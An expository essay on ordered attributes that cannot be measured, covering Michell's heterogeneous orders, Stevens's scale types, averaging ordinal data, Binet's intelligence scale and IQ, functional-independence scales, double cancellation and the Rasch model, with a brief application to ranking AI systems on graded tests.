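# Ordered attributes that cannot be measured, and what they mean for ranking AI systems

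## Order, distance and quantity

An attribute is a respect in which things can differ, such as length, nationality, reading ability or dangerousness. Many attributes come in degrees. For example, one prison can be more secure than another, and one argument can be more rigorous than another. Some of these attributes, such as length, can be measured in units. Others may allow only a ranking, because the difference between one degree and the next is of a different kind each time. This distinction belongs to the philosophy of measurement, and much of the debate about it concerns psychological tests. It also matters for artificial intelligence, where people rank systems by capability or safety, assign numbers to the ranks and often average the numbers.

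A degree is a position on an ordered attribute, and the difference between two degrees is whatever separates them. The difference between two lengths is another length. The difference between two degrees of reading ability may be a skill that one reader has and the other lacks, such as sounding out unfamiliar words. "Distance" is a suitable word for a difference in length, but using it for reading ability assumes without argument that this difference is also a quantity. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that people call any great difference of degree a distance "by a common metaphor" and then mistake one idea for the other.

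### Three kinds of attribute

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012) that psychologists have built a discipline on the metaphor Hume warned about. He sorts attributes into three kinds. A classification, such as nationality, has classes with no order among them. A quantity, such as length, has degrees that differ only in amount, so a metre added to ten metres is the same length as a metre added to a hundred. A heterogeneous order has ordered degrees, but the differences between them are of different kinds, so none of these differences is larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

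Michell takes an example of a heterogeneous order from Immanuel Kant. The concepts animal, vertebrate, mammal, primate and human form a series, each more specific than the one before. A backbone separates vertebrates from other animals, while features of a different kind separate humans from other primates. The order is real, but it makes no sense to ask which of those two steps is bigger because, as Michell argues, inclusion orders the concepts but not the steps between them.

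It is an open question how many everyday attributes can be ordered but not measured. People call procedures more or less efficient, songs more or less romantic and prisons more or less secure, but Michell thinks it rash to assume that every such attribute is a quantity. For example, one grade of prison might add a perimeter wall to locked cells, and the next might add searches of visitors. An inspector could rank these prisons without having a unit for comparing the security added by the wall with that added by the searches.

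Michell points out that ice, water and steam differ in kind, but their temperatures differ only in amount. So the evidence has to concern the differences between the degrees themselves, not just the differences between the things at those degrees.

### What a ranking requires and what a quantity adds

A ranking requires only that "higher than" be transitive (if a is higher than b and b is higher than c, then a is higher than c) and that nothing be higher than itself. To cover every pair, the ranking must also be complete, so that for any two things either one is higher or they are equal. Without completeness the result is a partial order. For example, a teacher might count one pupil as ahead of another only when that pupil does at least as well in both algebra and geometry, and better in at least one of them. If one pupil is better at algebra and the other is better at geometry, this rule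 leaves them unranked.

Numbers are easy to attach to a ranking. In *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, Rizza (2025) describes a recipe for numbering one person's preferences among a list of items. The first item gets any positive number. The second gets that number plus a half if the person prefers it to the first, and half that number otherwise. An item that falls between two others gets their midpoint, and so on down the list. The resulting numbers match the person's order of preference, but the distances between them come from the recipe, not from anything the person expressed. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, and replacing one such set with another is called an order-preserving relabelling.

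Length meets much stronger conditions, which Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, adapts from the mathematician Otto Hölder:

- Any two lengths a and b are either equal or differ by a third length c, so that a = b + c or b = a + c.
- Lengths add up to the same total in any order and any grouping: a + b = b + a, and a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c.
- Between any two different lengths there is another, and the series has no gaps.

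The condition about the third length matters most for rankings. The difference between two lengths is itself a length, so anyone who can compare lengths can also compare differences. If three rods measure 30, 50 and 90 centimetres, the difference between the first two is 20 centimetres and the difference between the last two is 40, twice as much. Together these make up the 60 centimetres between the shortest rod and the longest. Kant's series has no differences that can be compared and added in this way.

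Hölder proved in 1901 that when these conditions hold, any magnitude a is some positive real number r times any other magnitude b. The number r is the measure of a in units of b. Michell therefore defines measurement as discovering or estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit of the same attribute, which is how physicists have long understood the word.

Whether an attribute meets the conditions is an empirical question. Length can be tested directly with rods. If one rod exactly spans two others laid end to end, it must still span them when they swap places. Temperature and density cannot be tested this way, so the evidence that they are quantities is entirely indirect. Michell criticizes psychologists for building instruments without first finding out whether there was a quantity to measure.

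### Unknown distances and absent distances

The distances between the degrees of an ordered attribute may be unknown, or they may not exist at all. These two claims sound alike but have very different consequences.

If race officials record only the finishing places, the results don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. But there was a gap in time, and a stopwatch would have recorded it. By contrast, no instrument could determine whether the step from mammal to primate is larger than the step from primate to human, because that question has no answer.

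The philosopher Curt Ducasse denied that anyone could ever know that an ordered attribute is unmeasurable. He held that a failure to measure an attribute shows only that no one has managed it so far. Michell objects that, on this view, evidence could show that an attribute is a quantity but never that it is not. Kant's series is a counterexample to Ducasse's claim, which is so general that one counterexample is enough to refute it.

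It is easier to tell whether steps differ in kind in a series of concepts than in an ability or a risk, because the definitions of the concepts state what each step adds. With an ability or a risk, somebody has to find out what each step adds. The hypothesis that the steps differ in kind therefore needs evidence, just as the hypothesis that they are equal does. Michell puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to be measuring.

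### Stevens's four scales

The usual vocabulary for scales makes the distinction hard to see. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, which used as its test case a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), where he proposed a broader definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules would give different types of scale. Each type allows only those relabellings that preserve the information the scale carries.

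| Scale | What the numbers convey | Relabellings allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same class or different class | Any one-to-one replacement | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Rank as well | Any replacement that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equality of differences as well | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Equality of ratios as well, with a true zero | x′ = ax, with a positive | Length in inches or feet |

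Michell objects to the top two rows, the nominal and ordinal scales. Names could replace the numerals in a nominal scale, and letters of the alphabet could replace them in an ordinal scale, with no loss of information. Interval and ratio scales carry information that is itself numerical. Calling all four "measurement" hides this difference, and a researcher who accepts the label has no reason to ask whether the attribute is a quantity at all. Stevens's definition has spread widely. Michell found 44 books that defined measurement in the psychology library of a large European university. Of these, 39 gave a definition like Stevens's, and none gave anything like the physicists' definition.

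The ordinal row also does not distinguish between the two situations that the race and Kant's series illustrate. Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that successive intervals are unequal in size. This warning applies to the race, where the intervals have sizes, but not to a heterogeneous order, where they have none.

### Averages on ordinal scales

Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should take means of ordinal data, but he added that doing so often gives useful results and that banning it would probably do no good. His concern applies when, for example, two AI systems each take two tests, each graded in four levels. System A reaches levels 1 and 4, and system B reaches level 2 on both. The mean is 2.5 for A and 2 for B, so A appears to be ahead.

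If we relabel the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 5, 6 and 7, their order and the systems' performance stay the same, but B now has the higher mean. A's results become 1 and 7, which average 4, while B's are both 5. If the labels convey only order, we have no reason to prefer either set of numbers, so the results do not settle which system is better on average.

The only relevant difference between the two sets of labels is which step is larger. The step from the lowest level to the next is smaller than the step from there to the top in the original labels (1 against 2), but larger in the new ones (4 against 2).

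Some comparisons of means hold under every order-preserving relabelling of the levels. Let G_A(x) be the share of A's results that lie at or below level x, and G_B(x) the share of B's. A has the higher mean under every such relabelling exactly when G_A(x) ≤ G_B(x) at every level and G_A(x) < G_B(x) at one or more levels. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Neither A nor B dominates the other in the example, because half of A's results and none of B's lie at level 1, while half of A's and all of B's lie at level 2 or below. If A had reached levels 2 and 4 and B levels 2 and 3, A would have had the higher mean under every order-preserving relabelling.

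Real data can sometimes show which of two groups has the higher average even when the answers have only an order. Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition (Or, When Using Ordinal Scales to Compare Groups is OK)*, cites American survey results that the economist Richard Easterlin published in 1974. In the highest income group, 4 per cent of people called themselves "not very happy", compared with 13 per cent in the lowest. The shares for "fairly happy" or worse were 41 and 68 per cent. Because the poorer group had the larger share in both cases, it has the lower average under any numbering that keeps the answers in order.

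Dominance is a demanding condition, and Cristian Larroulet Philippi, a philosopher of science, argues that researchers can often do without it. They do not need to know that all the steps on a scale are equal. They need only the one comparison of steps on which their result depends. For the two AI systems, call that comparison K: the step from level 2 to level 4 is larger than the step from level 1 to level 2. Let H be the hypothesis that A is better on average. The test results, E, establish that H is true if and only if K is. If H and K were independent beforehand, then

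P(H | E) = P(H)P(K) / [P(H)P(K) + P(not H)P(not K)].

The results therefore raise the probability of H whenever K is more likely than not. Someone who gave H a probability of 0.3 and K a probability of 0.8 should raise the probability of H to about 0.63.

Larroulet Philippi argues that it is incoherent always to give K even odds on an ordinal scale, as a defender of the ban on averages might propose. The step from level 2 to level 4 includes the step from 2 to 3 and more, so it is more likely than the step from 2 to 3 to exceed the step from 1 to 2, and the two probabilities cannot both be 0.5.

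Partial knowledge of this kind is not rare. Mohs's scale of mineral hardness is the textbook ordinal scale. It runs from 1 to 10, and a harder mineral scratches a softer one. But Friedrich Mohs also drew specimens across a file, noted their resistance and the noise they made, and chose his ten minerals so that the steps would not be too disproportionate. Later indentation tests found each step roughly 60 per cent larger than the one before, except the last, which is much larger. To conclude that minerals at 1, 2, 3 and 8 are harder on average than minerals at 2, 2, 3 and 3, someone has only to believe that the step from 1 to 2 is smaller than the five steps from 3 to 8 combined, which is clearly true on the indentation figures.

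A companion article by the same philosopher, *On Measurement Scales* (2022), argues that "ordinal" and "interval" mark two ends of a range of beliefs about the steps, and that researchers' beliefs will probably sometimes fall between them. Rizza replies that the mathematical theory of measurement never ruled out intermediate scales, and that researchers who rely on beliefs about steps still have to include those beliefs in a model and check that its assumptions are consistent.

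An example in Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* shows most clearly where such beliefs enter the reasoning. A chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men average 3.2 and the women 2.1, and a statistical test finds the difference significant. That conclusion is sound for the numbers the employees chose, but a conclusion about how satisfied they are also requires an assumption connecting the numbers with satisfaction, which no statistical test supplies.

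The assumption cannot be made for a heterogeneous order. K compares the sizes of two steps, and if the steps have no sizes, K is neither true nor false, and evidence cannot make it more probable. Larroulet Philippi allows that talk of intervals may make little sense for some scales, and mentions house numbers and alphabetical lists. Dominance still works in such cases because it depends only on order. It can place A ahead of B even though there is no amount by which A is ahead. If A and B have the same number of results and A's dominate B's, then A's best is at least as high as B's best, A's second best is at least as high as B's second best, and so on, with A strictly higher somewhere.

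## Binet's intelligence scale

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet wrote that his intelligence test ranked children without measuring their intelligence. He had built the test with the psychiatrist Théodore Simon. *Intelligence test*, an entry in DicoPolHiS, a dictionary of the politics of health, calls it the first widely used intelligence test. Michell thinks Binet meant that intelligence is a heterogeneous order, and agrees with him.

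### Thirty tests in order of difficulty

Paris was about to open special classes for children who could not keep up at school, and officials needed a way to choose the pupils. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, complained that doctors listened to the parents and scarcely looked at the child. Some parents had reason to mislead the doctors, because they wanted either to keep their child in the ordinary school or to get the free board and lodging of an institution. Binet therefore proposed to examine the child directly. He wanted to know only the child's present intellectual level, not its causes or the prospects of improvement, and he left reading and writing out of the examination to separate intelligence from schooling.

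The scale consists of thirty short tests, which Binet arranged from the easiest to the hardest. These nine show the range:

| Place | Task | What Binet thought it called for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a lighted match with the eyes | Coordination of head and eyes |
| 4 | Tell chocolate from a cube of wood by sight | Recognition of food |
| 7 | Hand over a cup, a key or a string on request | Links between things and their names |
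| 11 | Repeat three digits | Immediate memory and attention |
| 16 | Say from memory how a fly differs from a butterfly | A notion of difference, some power of observation |
| 22 | Put five boxes in order of weight, from 15 grams to 3 | Concentration and a sense of weight |
| 24 | Find rhymes for *obéissance* (obedience) | Vocabulary and suppleness of mind |
| 28 | Work out the time if the hands of a clock changed places | Reasoning, attention and visual imagery |
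| 30 | Explain the difference between esteem and affection | Abstract thought and vocabulary |

An examiner saw each child in a quiet room and gave at least ten tests in no more than twenty minutes. The examiner marked a complete answer with a plus sign, a partial one with a fraction, a failure with a minus sign and an absurdity with an exclamation mark. Examiners did not have to give the tests in order, since a practised examiner could soon find the decisive ones.

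Binet and Simon determined a child's level by comparing the child with normal children. In their trials, five-year-olds could repeat three digits, say which of two boxes was heavier and define a fork, but they could not explain how a fly differs from a butterfly. Eight of nine seven-year-olds could give at least one correct difference of this kind. One twelve-year-old boy performed at roughly the level of a seven-year-old, so Binet and Simon described him as five years behind.

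The thirty tests marked fewer than thirty levels. Binet found that backward children who could hand over a named object could generally also find things in a picture and name them, so he gave those three tests equal rank. Together they marked the border between idiocy and imbecility, which were medical categories at the time.

### "A hierarchy among diverse intelligences"

Binet explained that the scale did not measure intelligence because intellectual qualities are "not superposable". He wrote that it provides "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, the American psychologist who adapted the scale at Stanford University, underlined the words about a hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside them. According to Michell, nobody raised Binet's point as an objection to testing again.

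To superpose two things is to lay one on the other. A carpenter can lay rods together to check that they are equal, then count how many fit along a plank. Nobody can compare the ability to name a cup with the ability to find a rhyme in this way. Psychologists of Binet's day concluded that without such a check there could be no equal units to count.

This argument rules out too much. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, points out that if people could measure only what they can physically combine, they could not measure temperature or the masses of planets. Nobody defends that restriction today. If intellectual qualities cannot be superposed, that rules out only one way of measuring them.

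A better argument comes from the words that puzzled Terman. If the intelligences at different levels are "diverse", a child who moves up the scale acquires something of a new kind each time, so the steps have no sizes that any method could compare.

### The dispute over measuring sensations

Michell thinks Binet took this idea from a dispute about sensations. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, trained as a physicist, claimed to have found ways to measure the intensity of sensations, in the physicist's sense of "measure".

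The assumption behind Fechner's project dates from the Middle Ages. Aristotle's followers had held that a hotter body has a different quality from a cooler one, rather than more of the same quality. John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, argued instead that a quality such as whiteness or charity changes in degree by gaining or losing parts that are all alike. Later in the fourteenth century, the French scholar Nicole Oresme wrote that people could fittingly imagine measuring intensities as they measure lines. Michell credits this way of thinking with preparing scientists to measure velocity, density and temperature, but also blames it for the presumption that anything with degrees must be measurable.

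The French mathematician Jules Tannery challenged Fechner in 1875. He argued that a length added to another length is exactly the same kind of thing as the original, but that sensations of heat do not work this way. If an object in a person's hand gets steadily hotter, the feeling of warmth eventually turns into pain, and Tannery thought the sensations in between also differ in kind, though less.

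Larroulet Philippi finds two weaknesses in this argument. First, if sensations can differ in kind to a greater or lesser extent, Tannery needed to say how much difference makes measurement impossible, and he did not. Second, Tannery pointed out that warmth and pain involve different nerves, but this does not show that they differ in kind. One object can be fragile because its atoms are irregularly arranged and another because the bonds between its molecules are weak, without their degrees of fragility differing in kind.

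Johannes von Kries, a German physiologist, made the point about steps more directly in 1882. He imagined a series of sensations of increasing intensity and argued that it makes no sense to call one step equal to another. He compared this to asking what length is equal to a second of time. He also could not understand what it would mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. Von Kries expected anyone who thought about it impartially to agree, but Fechner, who had thought about it for years, disagreed. Larroulet Philippi observes that saying you cannot conceive of something is unlikely to persuade people who believe they can.

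The philosopher Henri Bergson agreed in 1889 that sensations are not quantities, and he concluded that they have no order either. He believed that one degree can be greater than another only by containing it, as a large space contains a small one, so anything with an order would have to be a quantity. On his view, a severe pain differs from a mild one only in kind, and the impression that it is "more" pain comes from the circumstances in which people feel it.

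Binet could not have accepted Bergson's premise that order implies quantity. It would follow that either intelligence is measurable or the ranking of children is an illusion, and Binet rejected both. His position is closer to that of Tannery, who allowed that sensations have an order even though the differences between them vary in kind. Kant's series of concepts shows that this position is consistent.

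Michell admits he has only circumstantial evidence that Binet had this debate in mind. Binet wanted to lead experimental psychology in France, where Bergson's attack on the measurement of sensation was well known. Binet referred to Bergson in other writings, and Bergson referred to Tannery. This makes it likely that Binet knew the argument, but not that he was thinking of it when he wrote about "diverse intelligences". Binet might equally have got the idea from watching children attempt thirty very different tasks.

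### What harder tests require

Michell also defends Binet's conclusion without relying on the history. Suppose a mathematics test has three items, in order of difficulty: adding two whole numbers, adding two fractions and solving an equation. A pupil who can do the first has to learn about common denominators to do the second, and then how to handle an unknown to do the third. Michell argues that on any test of a single ability, the knowledge, skills and strategies that separate one level of difficulty from the next will differ in this way. A degree of mathematical ability is then a set of such resources, and the differences between degrees are differences in kind.

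The argument is strongest when each resource is something a pupil either has or lacks. Suppose the only extra thing the equation required were knowledge of common denominators. Every pupil who could add the fractions would already have that knowledge, so the equation would be no harder for them. If the equation is harder, it must require something that adding the fractions does not.

The argument is less convincing when items differ in amount. Binet and Simon's revised scale of 1908 has children repeat three digits at age four, five at age seven and seven at age twelve. The harder versions seem to require more of the same ability, but a child might manage seven digits by grouping them, which is a new strategy rather than a larger memory. Only evidence about how children do the task could settle this, and the content of the test items does not provide it.

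Binet's account of intelligence gives some support to each side. He thought that intelligence rests on one fundamental faculty, judgment, which he also called good sense. If every test drew on judgment, thirty dissimilar tasks might still reveal different amounts of a single thing. However, he conceded that nobody can test the judgment of children under two, so the lowest tests assess coordination and the beginnings of attention and memory, and he described memory as independent of judgment. He also wrote that one late test, in which a child draws the holes a folded and cut sheet of paper will have when opened, rests on "entirely different faculties" from the earlier tests. So by his own description, children at the bottom and the top of the scale differ in more than the amount of one faculty.

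Many psychologists would reply that the ability a test reveals is distinct from the skills the test requires. On this view, mathematical ability is an unobserved attribute that explains why a pupil acquires the skills, and it could be a quantity even if the skills are all different. Larroulet Philippi accepts that psychologists can reply this way, but adds that merely supposing such a quantity exists does not answer Michell, and that they would have to use the supposition to discover something.

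Michell's view has testable practical consequences. If the degrees of an ability differ in kind, teaching that helps pupils at one level may not help those at another. A list of the operations a pupil can perform would also be more useful than a score of 20 out of 30.

If higher ability means having all the skills of a lower level and some more, children can form a single ranking only if they acquire the skills in the same order. Binet and Simon found that they do not. The twelve-year-old who was five years behind had a better memory for digits and sentences than another boy, aged eleven. But he kept getting the order of the five weights wrong, while the younger boy got it right five times running. Neither boy had all the other's abilities, so by this standard neither ranks above the other. Binet and Simon nevertheless placed the younger boy slightly higher, because they valued judgment more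 than memory.

### Mental age and the intelligence quotient

The 1908 revision handled such cases with a rule. Binet and Simon sorted the tests by the age at which normal children pass them, from three to thirteen. A child's level was the highest age at which he passed all the tests, or all but one, plus a year for every five tests he passed above that age. For example, a nine-year-old who failed two of the tests for age nine and two of those for age ten started at level eight. If he passed three tests for each of those ages, the six passes moved him up to nine, and he counted as normal for his age.

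Under this rule, any five tests count as a year, whether the child has repeated digits, found rhymes or named coins. Binet and Simon admitted that the rule was arbitrary and that a different one could have given quite different results. They warned that phrases such as "the intelligence of a child of seven" could therefore mislead, and they denied that anyone could measure intelligence the way we measure height.

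A level on this scale later became known as a mental age. Mental ages are expressed in years, and the difference between two of them is a quantity of time, the time that normal children take to get from one level to the other. For example, if children in a village usually learn to walk at one and to ride a bicycle at six, the two achievements are five years apart, but it does not follow that cycling takes five more units of some ability than walking does.

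The intelligence quotient, or IQ, added another calculation. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Terman multiplied the result by 100:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age.

A four-year-old with a mental age of six has an IQ of 150, and so does an eight-year-old with a mental age of twelve. On the 1908 scale, the younger child's advance might consist of counting four coins and telling morning from evening, and the older child's of repeating seven digits and finding three rhymes. Their equal scores show only that each child's mental age is one and a half times the actual age, not that the two are ahead by the same amount of intelligence. Among children of exactly the same age, IQ gives the same ranking as mental age because every mental age is divided by the same number, so the division can change the ranking only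 when the children differ in age.

Terman published his version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. According to Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing*, a chapter in a university textbook, it was among the first intelligence tests that Americans widely adopted. Binet's purpose had been clinical, but Martin, in *La mesure en psychologie de Binet à Thurstone, 1900-1930*, describes how the tests became instruments of large-scale selection and of eugenic and hereditarian policies in the United States. He argues that over the same period psychologists stopped thinking of intelligence as something qualitative with many forms and began to treat it as a single quantity.

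Michell quotes two statements that show how far opinion had moved from Binet's. In 1914 Margaret Drummond, an advocate of the tests, wrote that Binet's ideal had been a scale that measured intelligence much as a foot-rule measures height, a comparison he and Simon had rejected six years earlier. In 1918 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote, "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount." If this were true, the existence of intelligence would be enough to show that it is a quantity. But Kant's series is a counterexample, as it was to Ducasse's claim.

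### "Equivalent to a measure"

Binet himself gave later psychologists some encouragement to treat his scale as a measure. In the same sentence in which he denied that it measured intelligence, he called the classification "equivalent to a measure" for "the necessities of practice". In 1987, Roy Nash accused him of "intellectual bad faith" for claiming the benefits of measurement while knowing that he had not measured intelligence.

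Some evidence supports this charge. Binet called his invention a "measuring scale of intelligence" and said his purpose was to measure a child's intellectual capacity. He also promised to show how many years ahead or behind a child was. In 1908 he and Simon praised psychologists who ignored theoretical discussions about whether intelligence is measurable and worked on solving the problem.

Michell prefers to read the concession as pragmatic, meaning that Binet thought the philosophers' objection was correct but made no difference to anything he wanted to do with the scale. Binet had failed to get a teaching post in psychology at the Sorbonne because he had no formal training in philosophy, and Michell suspects he also wanted to show contempt for Bergson, whom he blames for the setback.

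The pragmatic reading fits the texts better, whether or not a grudge against Bergson also played a part. Binet used the word "measure" carelessly, but he told his readers what he meant by it. In the paper that introduced the scale, he said that it did not measure intelligence, and he cited in a footnote an earlier work in which he had distinguished measurement from classification. People who act in bad faith usually hide such facts. His 1908 warnings about the arbitrary rule would also be strange if he wanted readers to mistake his levels for measurements.

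Whether he was right about practice depends on how the scale is used. If a school gives the twenty places in a special class to the lowest-ranking children, it needs only the ranking, because any relabelling of the levels that preserved their order would select the same twenty. Michell agrees that most practical decisions based on psychological tests need only a ranking. But suppose the school tries two teaching methods and asks which one raised the children's mental age more on average. One method might take children from level four to level six, and the other from level eight to level nine. The first gain is larger in years, but if the levels form a heterogeneous order, the question of which group gained more intelligence has no answer.

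## Independence in daily activities

Michell's clearest example of a heterogeneous order is a scale of functional independence in old age, which records the everyday tasks a person can still do without help. It has twelve tasks, and people typically lose the ability to do them in this order:

1. Climbing stairs
2. Getting into a bathtub
3. Bathing
4. Walking
5. Dressing the upper body
6. Using the toilet
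7. Getting into bed
8. Dressing the lower body
9. Moving about without a wheelchair
10. Controlling the bladder
11. Grooming
12. Controlling the bowels

Larroulet Philippi gives several reasons for Michell's choice. Functional independence is not a mental attribute, so the example avoids the special difficulties of measuring minds. The attribute also looks more like a ranking than a quantity at first sight. Yet the psychologist Susan Embretson reported in 2006 that data from the scale fit the Rasch model, a statistical model of test performance. Many psychometricians, who design and analyse psychological tests, take such a fit as evidence of measurement.

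### Ranking people by inclusion

Suppose three residents of a care home can manage the following tasks:

- P1: {grooming}
- P2: {grooming, dressing}
- P3: {grooming, dressing, bathing}

Michell counts one person as more independent than another if she can do everything the other can and at least one thing more. By this rule, P3 ranks above P2, and P2 above P1. The ranking requires no numbers, because it depends only on whether one person's set of tasks contains all of another's and at least one more.

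P2 differs from P1 by {dressing}, and P3 differs from P2 by {bathing}. Neither set contains the other, so the rule that ranks the residents cannot rank the differences between them. The differences also share no unit. Differences of 20 and 40 centimetres both consist of centimetres, but dressing and bathing do not consist of smaller units of independence. Michell concludes that neither difference is larger than the other and that they are not equal.

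Michell denies that dressing and bathing each add an amount of independence, even an unknown one. He asks what a loss of independence could be, other than becoming unable to do some particular task. In a passage that Larroulet Philippi quotes, he writes, "There is no homogeneous stuff, independence, adhering in various amounts to each person."

We can still compare a few differences. P2 differs from P1 by {dressing}, and P3 differs from P1 by {dressing, bathing}. The second set contains the first, so the difference between P1 and P3 is greater. But this follows from the ranking of the people and would be true of any ordered attribute. We can't use the ranking to compare two differences when neither contains the other.

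Inclusion orders the residents as it orders Kant's series of concepts, but the order of the concepts is guaranteed by their definitions. Anything human must be a mammal, whereas a person can lose the ability to dress and still be able to bathe. As with children's skills, inclusion therefore gives a complete ranking only if everyone loses the abilities in the same order.

Inclusion also explains how one thing can have more of an attribute than another without there being an amount by which it has more. Many philosophers have thought this impossible. In 1899 Hastings Rashdall found the idea that "more" might not involve quantity "so startling" that he declined to discuss it until someone had developed it further. Larroulet Philippi knows of only one recent attempt, Michell's, to explain what makes an attribute ordered but not quantitative.

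### Counting the tasks

Counting tasks gives a unit of independence only if every task contributes the same amount to independence, and the count alone is no reason to believe that. P1, P2 and P3 score 1, 2 and 3. The number of tasks is a quantity, so these scores are equally spaced as counts, but the differences in independence may not be equal.

The count also depends on how the scale divides daily activities into tasks. It lists dressing the upper body and dressing the lower body separately, and also separates getting into a bathtub from bathing. If it combined the two dressing tasks, someone who could no longer dress at all would lose one point instead of two, even though their abilities would be the same. Switching from centimetres to inches, by contrast, changes every length by the same factor.

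When people lose the tasks in a fixed order, you can tell from the count which tasks a person can still do. The sociologist Louis Guttman explained this principle in 1944. *Measurement and Mind*, a 2024 article on psychological measurement, quotes his remark that a person with a score of 2 has answered two particular questions correctly, "namely, the first and second". In the care home, a score of 2 would mean that a resident can still manage grooming and dressing. The number is then only a label for a set of abilities. Psychometricians call a test with this pattern a Guttman scale.

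The difference matters when a hospital compares two rehabilitation programmes. Suppose patients in one programme regain the ability to walk, and patients in the other regain the ability to get into a bathtub and bathe. The second group regains twice as many tasks, but only because the scale lists two tasks for having a bath. The hospital could instead record how many minutes of help each patient needs per day. That would measure carers' time rather than independence, just as a mental age is a number of years rather than an amount of intelligence.

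A physical measurement can give the same false impression. *Measurement and Mind* describes a blood test discussed by the mathematician Johann Pfanzagl, in which a technician adds sodium citrate to blood and records the height of the sediment in millimetres. More sediment indicates more intense disease. But a drug that lowers the sediment from 75 to 60 millimetres is not necessarily more effective than one that lowers it from 65 to 55. If the technician used more citrate or waited longer, the readings would not all be multiplied by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so two differences that were equal under the old procedure could be unequal under the new one.

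### The psychometricians' fallacy

Michell calls the inference from order to quantity "the psychometricians' fallacy" and says that most of the founders of psychometrics committed it. His paper *The psychometricians' fallacy* (2009) explains that the differences between degrees of a quantity are themselves ordered, and that this order satisfies double cancellation, solvability and the Archimedean condition. A mere ranking may lack this structure. The three conditions come from the theory of conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. The theory applies even to attributes that nobody can physically add together.

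Let a, b, c, x, y and z be any degrees of the attribute, and let a − x stand for the difference between a and x. Double cancellation requires that

if a − x ≥ b − y and b − z ≥ c − x, then a − z ≥ c − y.

Suppose a is at least as far above x as b is above y, and b is at least as far above z as c is above x. Then a must be at least as far above z as c is above y. Lengths always satisfy this condition, because if we add the first two inequalities, b and x appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third.

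Solvability requires the attribute to have enough degrees that any difference between two of them has an equal difference elsewhere on the attribute. The Archimedean condition rules out differences that are infinitely larger than others. Euclid used a similar idea for lengths. Enough copies of a shoe's length, laid end to end, will exceed the length of any room. No finite set of data can test solvability or the Archimedean condition directly, so the evidence has to come from testing double cancellation and more complicated cancellation conditions.

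A ranking of degrees does not guarantee double cancellation, because it leaves many comparisons between differences undecided. Michell separates the comparisons that follow from the ranking, such as the one between P1–P3 and P1–P2, from those that do not, and only the second group can provide evidence of quantity. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) makes the same division for ratios and finds equal numbers in each class. He concludes that order is half of quantity, and that people who infer quantity from order are "too clever by half".

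The care home could look for this evidence if its residents had good days and bad days. Suppose carers record how often three residents manage three tasks without help:

| Resident | Climbing stairs | Bathing | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ben | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| Cora | 20% | 30% | 70% |

Suppose also that a resident's chance of success depends only on how far her ability exceeds the difficulty of the task, so that a higher percentage means a larger difference. The table is consistent with a ranking because Ada does best at every task and Cora worst, and all three find stairs hardest and grooming easiest.

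Double cancellation still fails. Ada bathes successfully more often than Ben grooms himself (80 against 75 per cent), and Ben climbs stairs successfully more often than Cora bathes (35 against 30 per cent). If double cancellation held, Ada would climb stairs successfully at least as often as Cora grooms herself, but Ada succeeds 60 per cent of the time and Cora 70 per cent. No set of abilities for the residents and difficulties for the tasks could therefore produce this table by subtracting difficulty from ability.

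Each of these comparisons is between a more able person doing a harder task and a less able person doing an easier one. The ranking doesn't determine their results, so they are useful as a test. If the table had passed, the care home would still have had to check larger sets of comparisons for the more complicated cancellation conditions. Michell wrote in 2008 that researchers had worked out the right comparisons only for double and triple cancellation.

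### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. It assumes that success depends on the difference between a person's ability, θ, and the difficulty of an item, δ, and it specifies the relationship exactly:

P(success) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

where e is about 2.718. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and to 88 per cent if it is two units higher. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and each additional unit of ability multiplies them by e.

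Under the Rasch model, the ratio of two people's odds of success is the same for every task. If one resident's ability is one unit above another's, her odds of success are about 2.7 times his, whether the task is climbing stairs, bathing or using the washbasin. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties from a table of successes and failures, then check how closely the model reproduces the table.

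The resulting numbers look like an interval scale because a unit has the same effect on the odds everywhere on the scale. According to Michell, Embretson defends the model on these grounds, although she accepts that the attributes themselves have "no natural metric". Her defence concerns the odds and does not establish whether equal changes in them are equal amounts of independence.

The model does not require treating those steps as equal. Michell rewrites it by replacing each ability θ with e^θ and each difficulty δ with e^δ, so that the chance of success depends on a ratio instead of a difference. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 then become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Both versions predict the same successes and failures, but in the rewritten one the upper step is 2.7 times as large as the lower.

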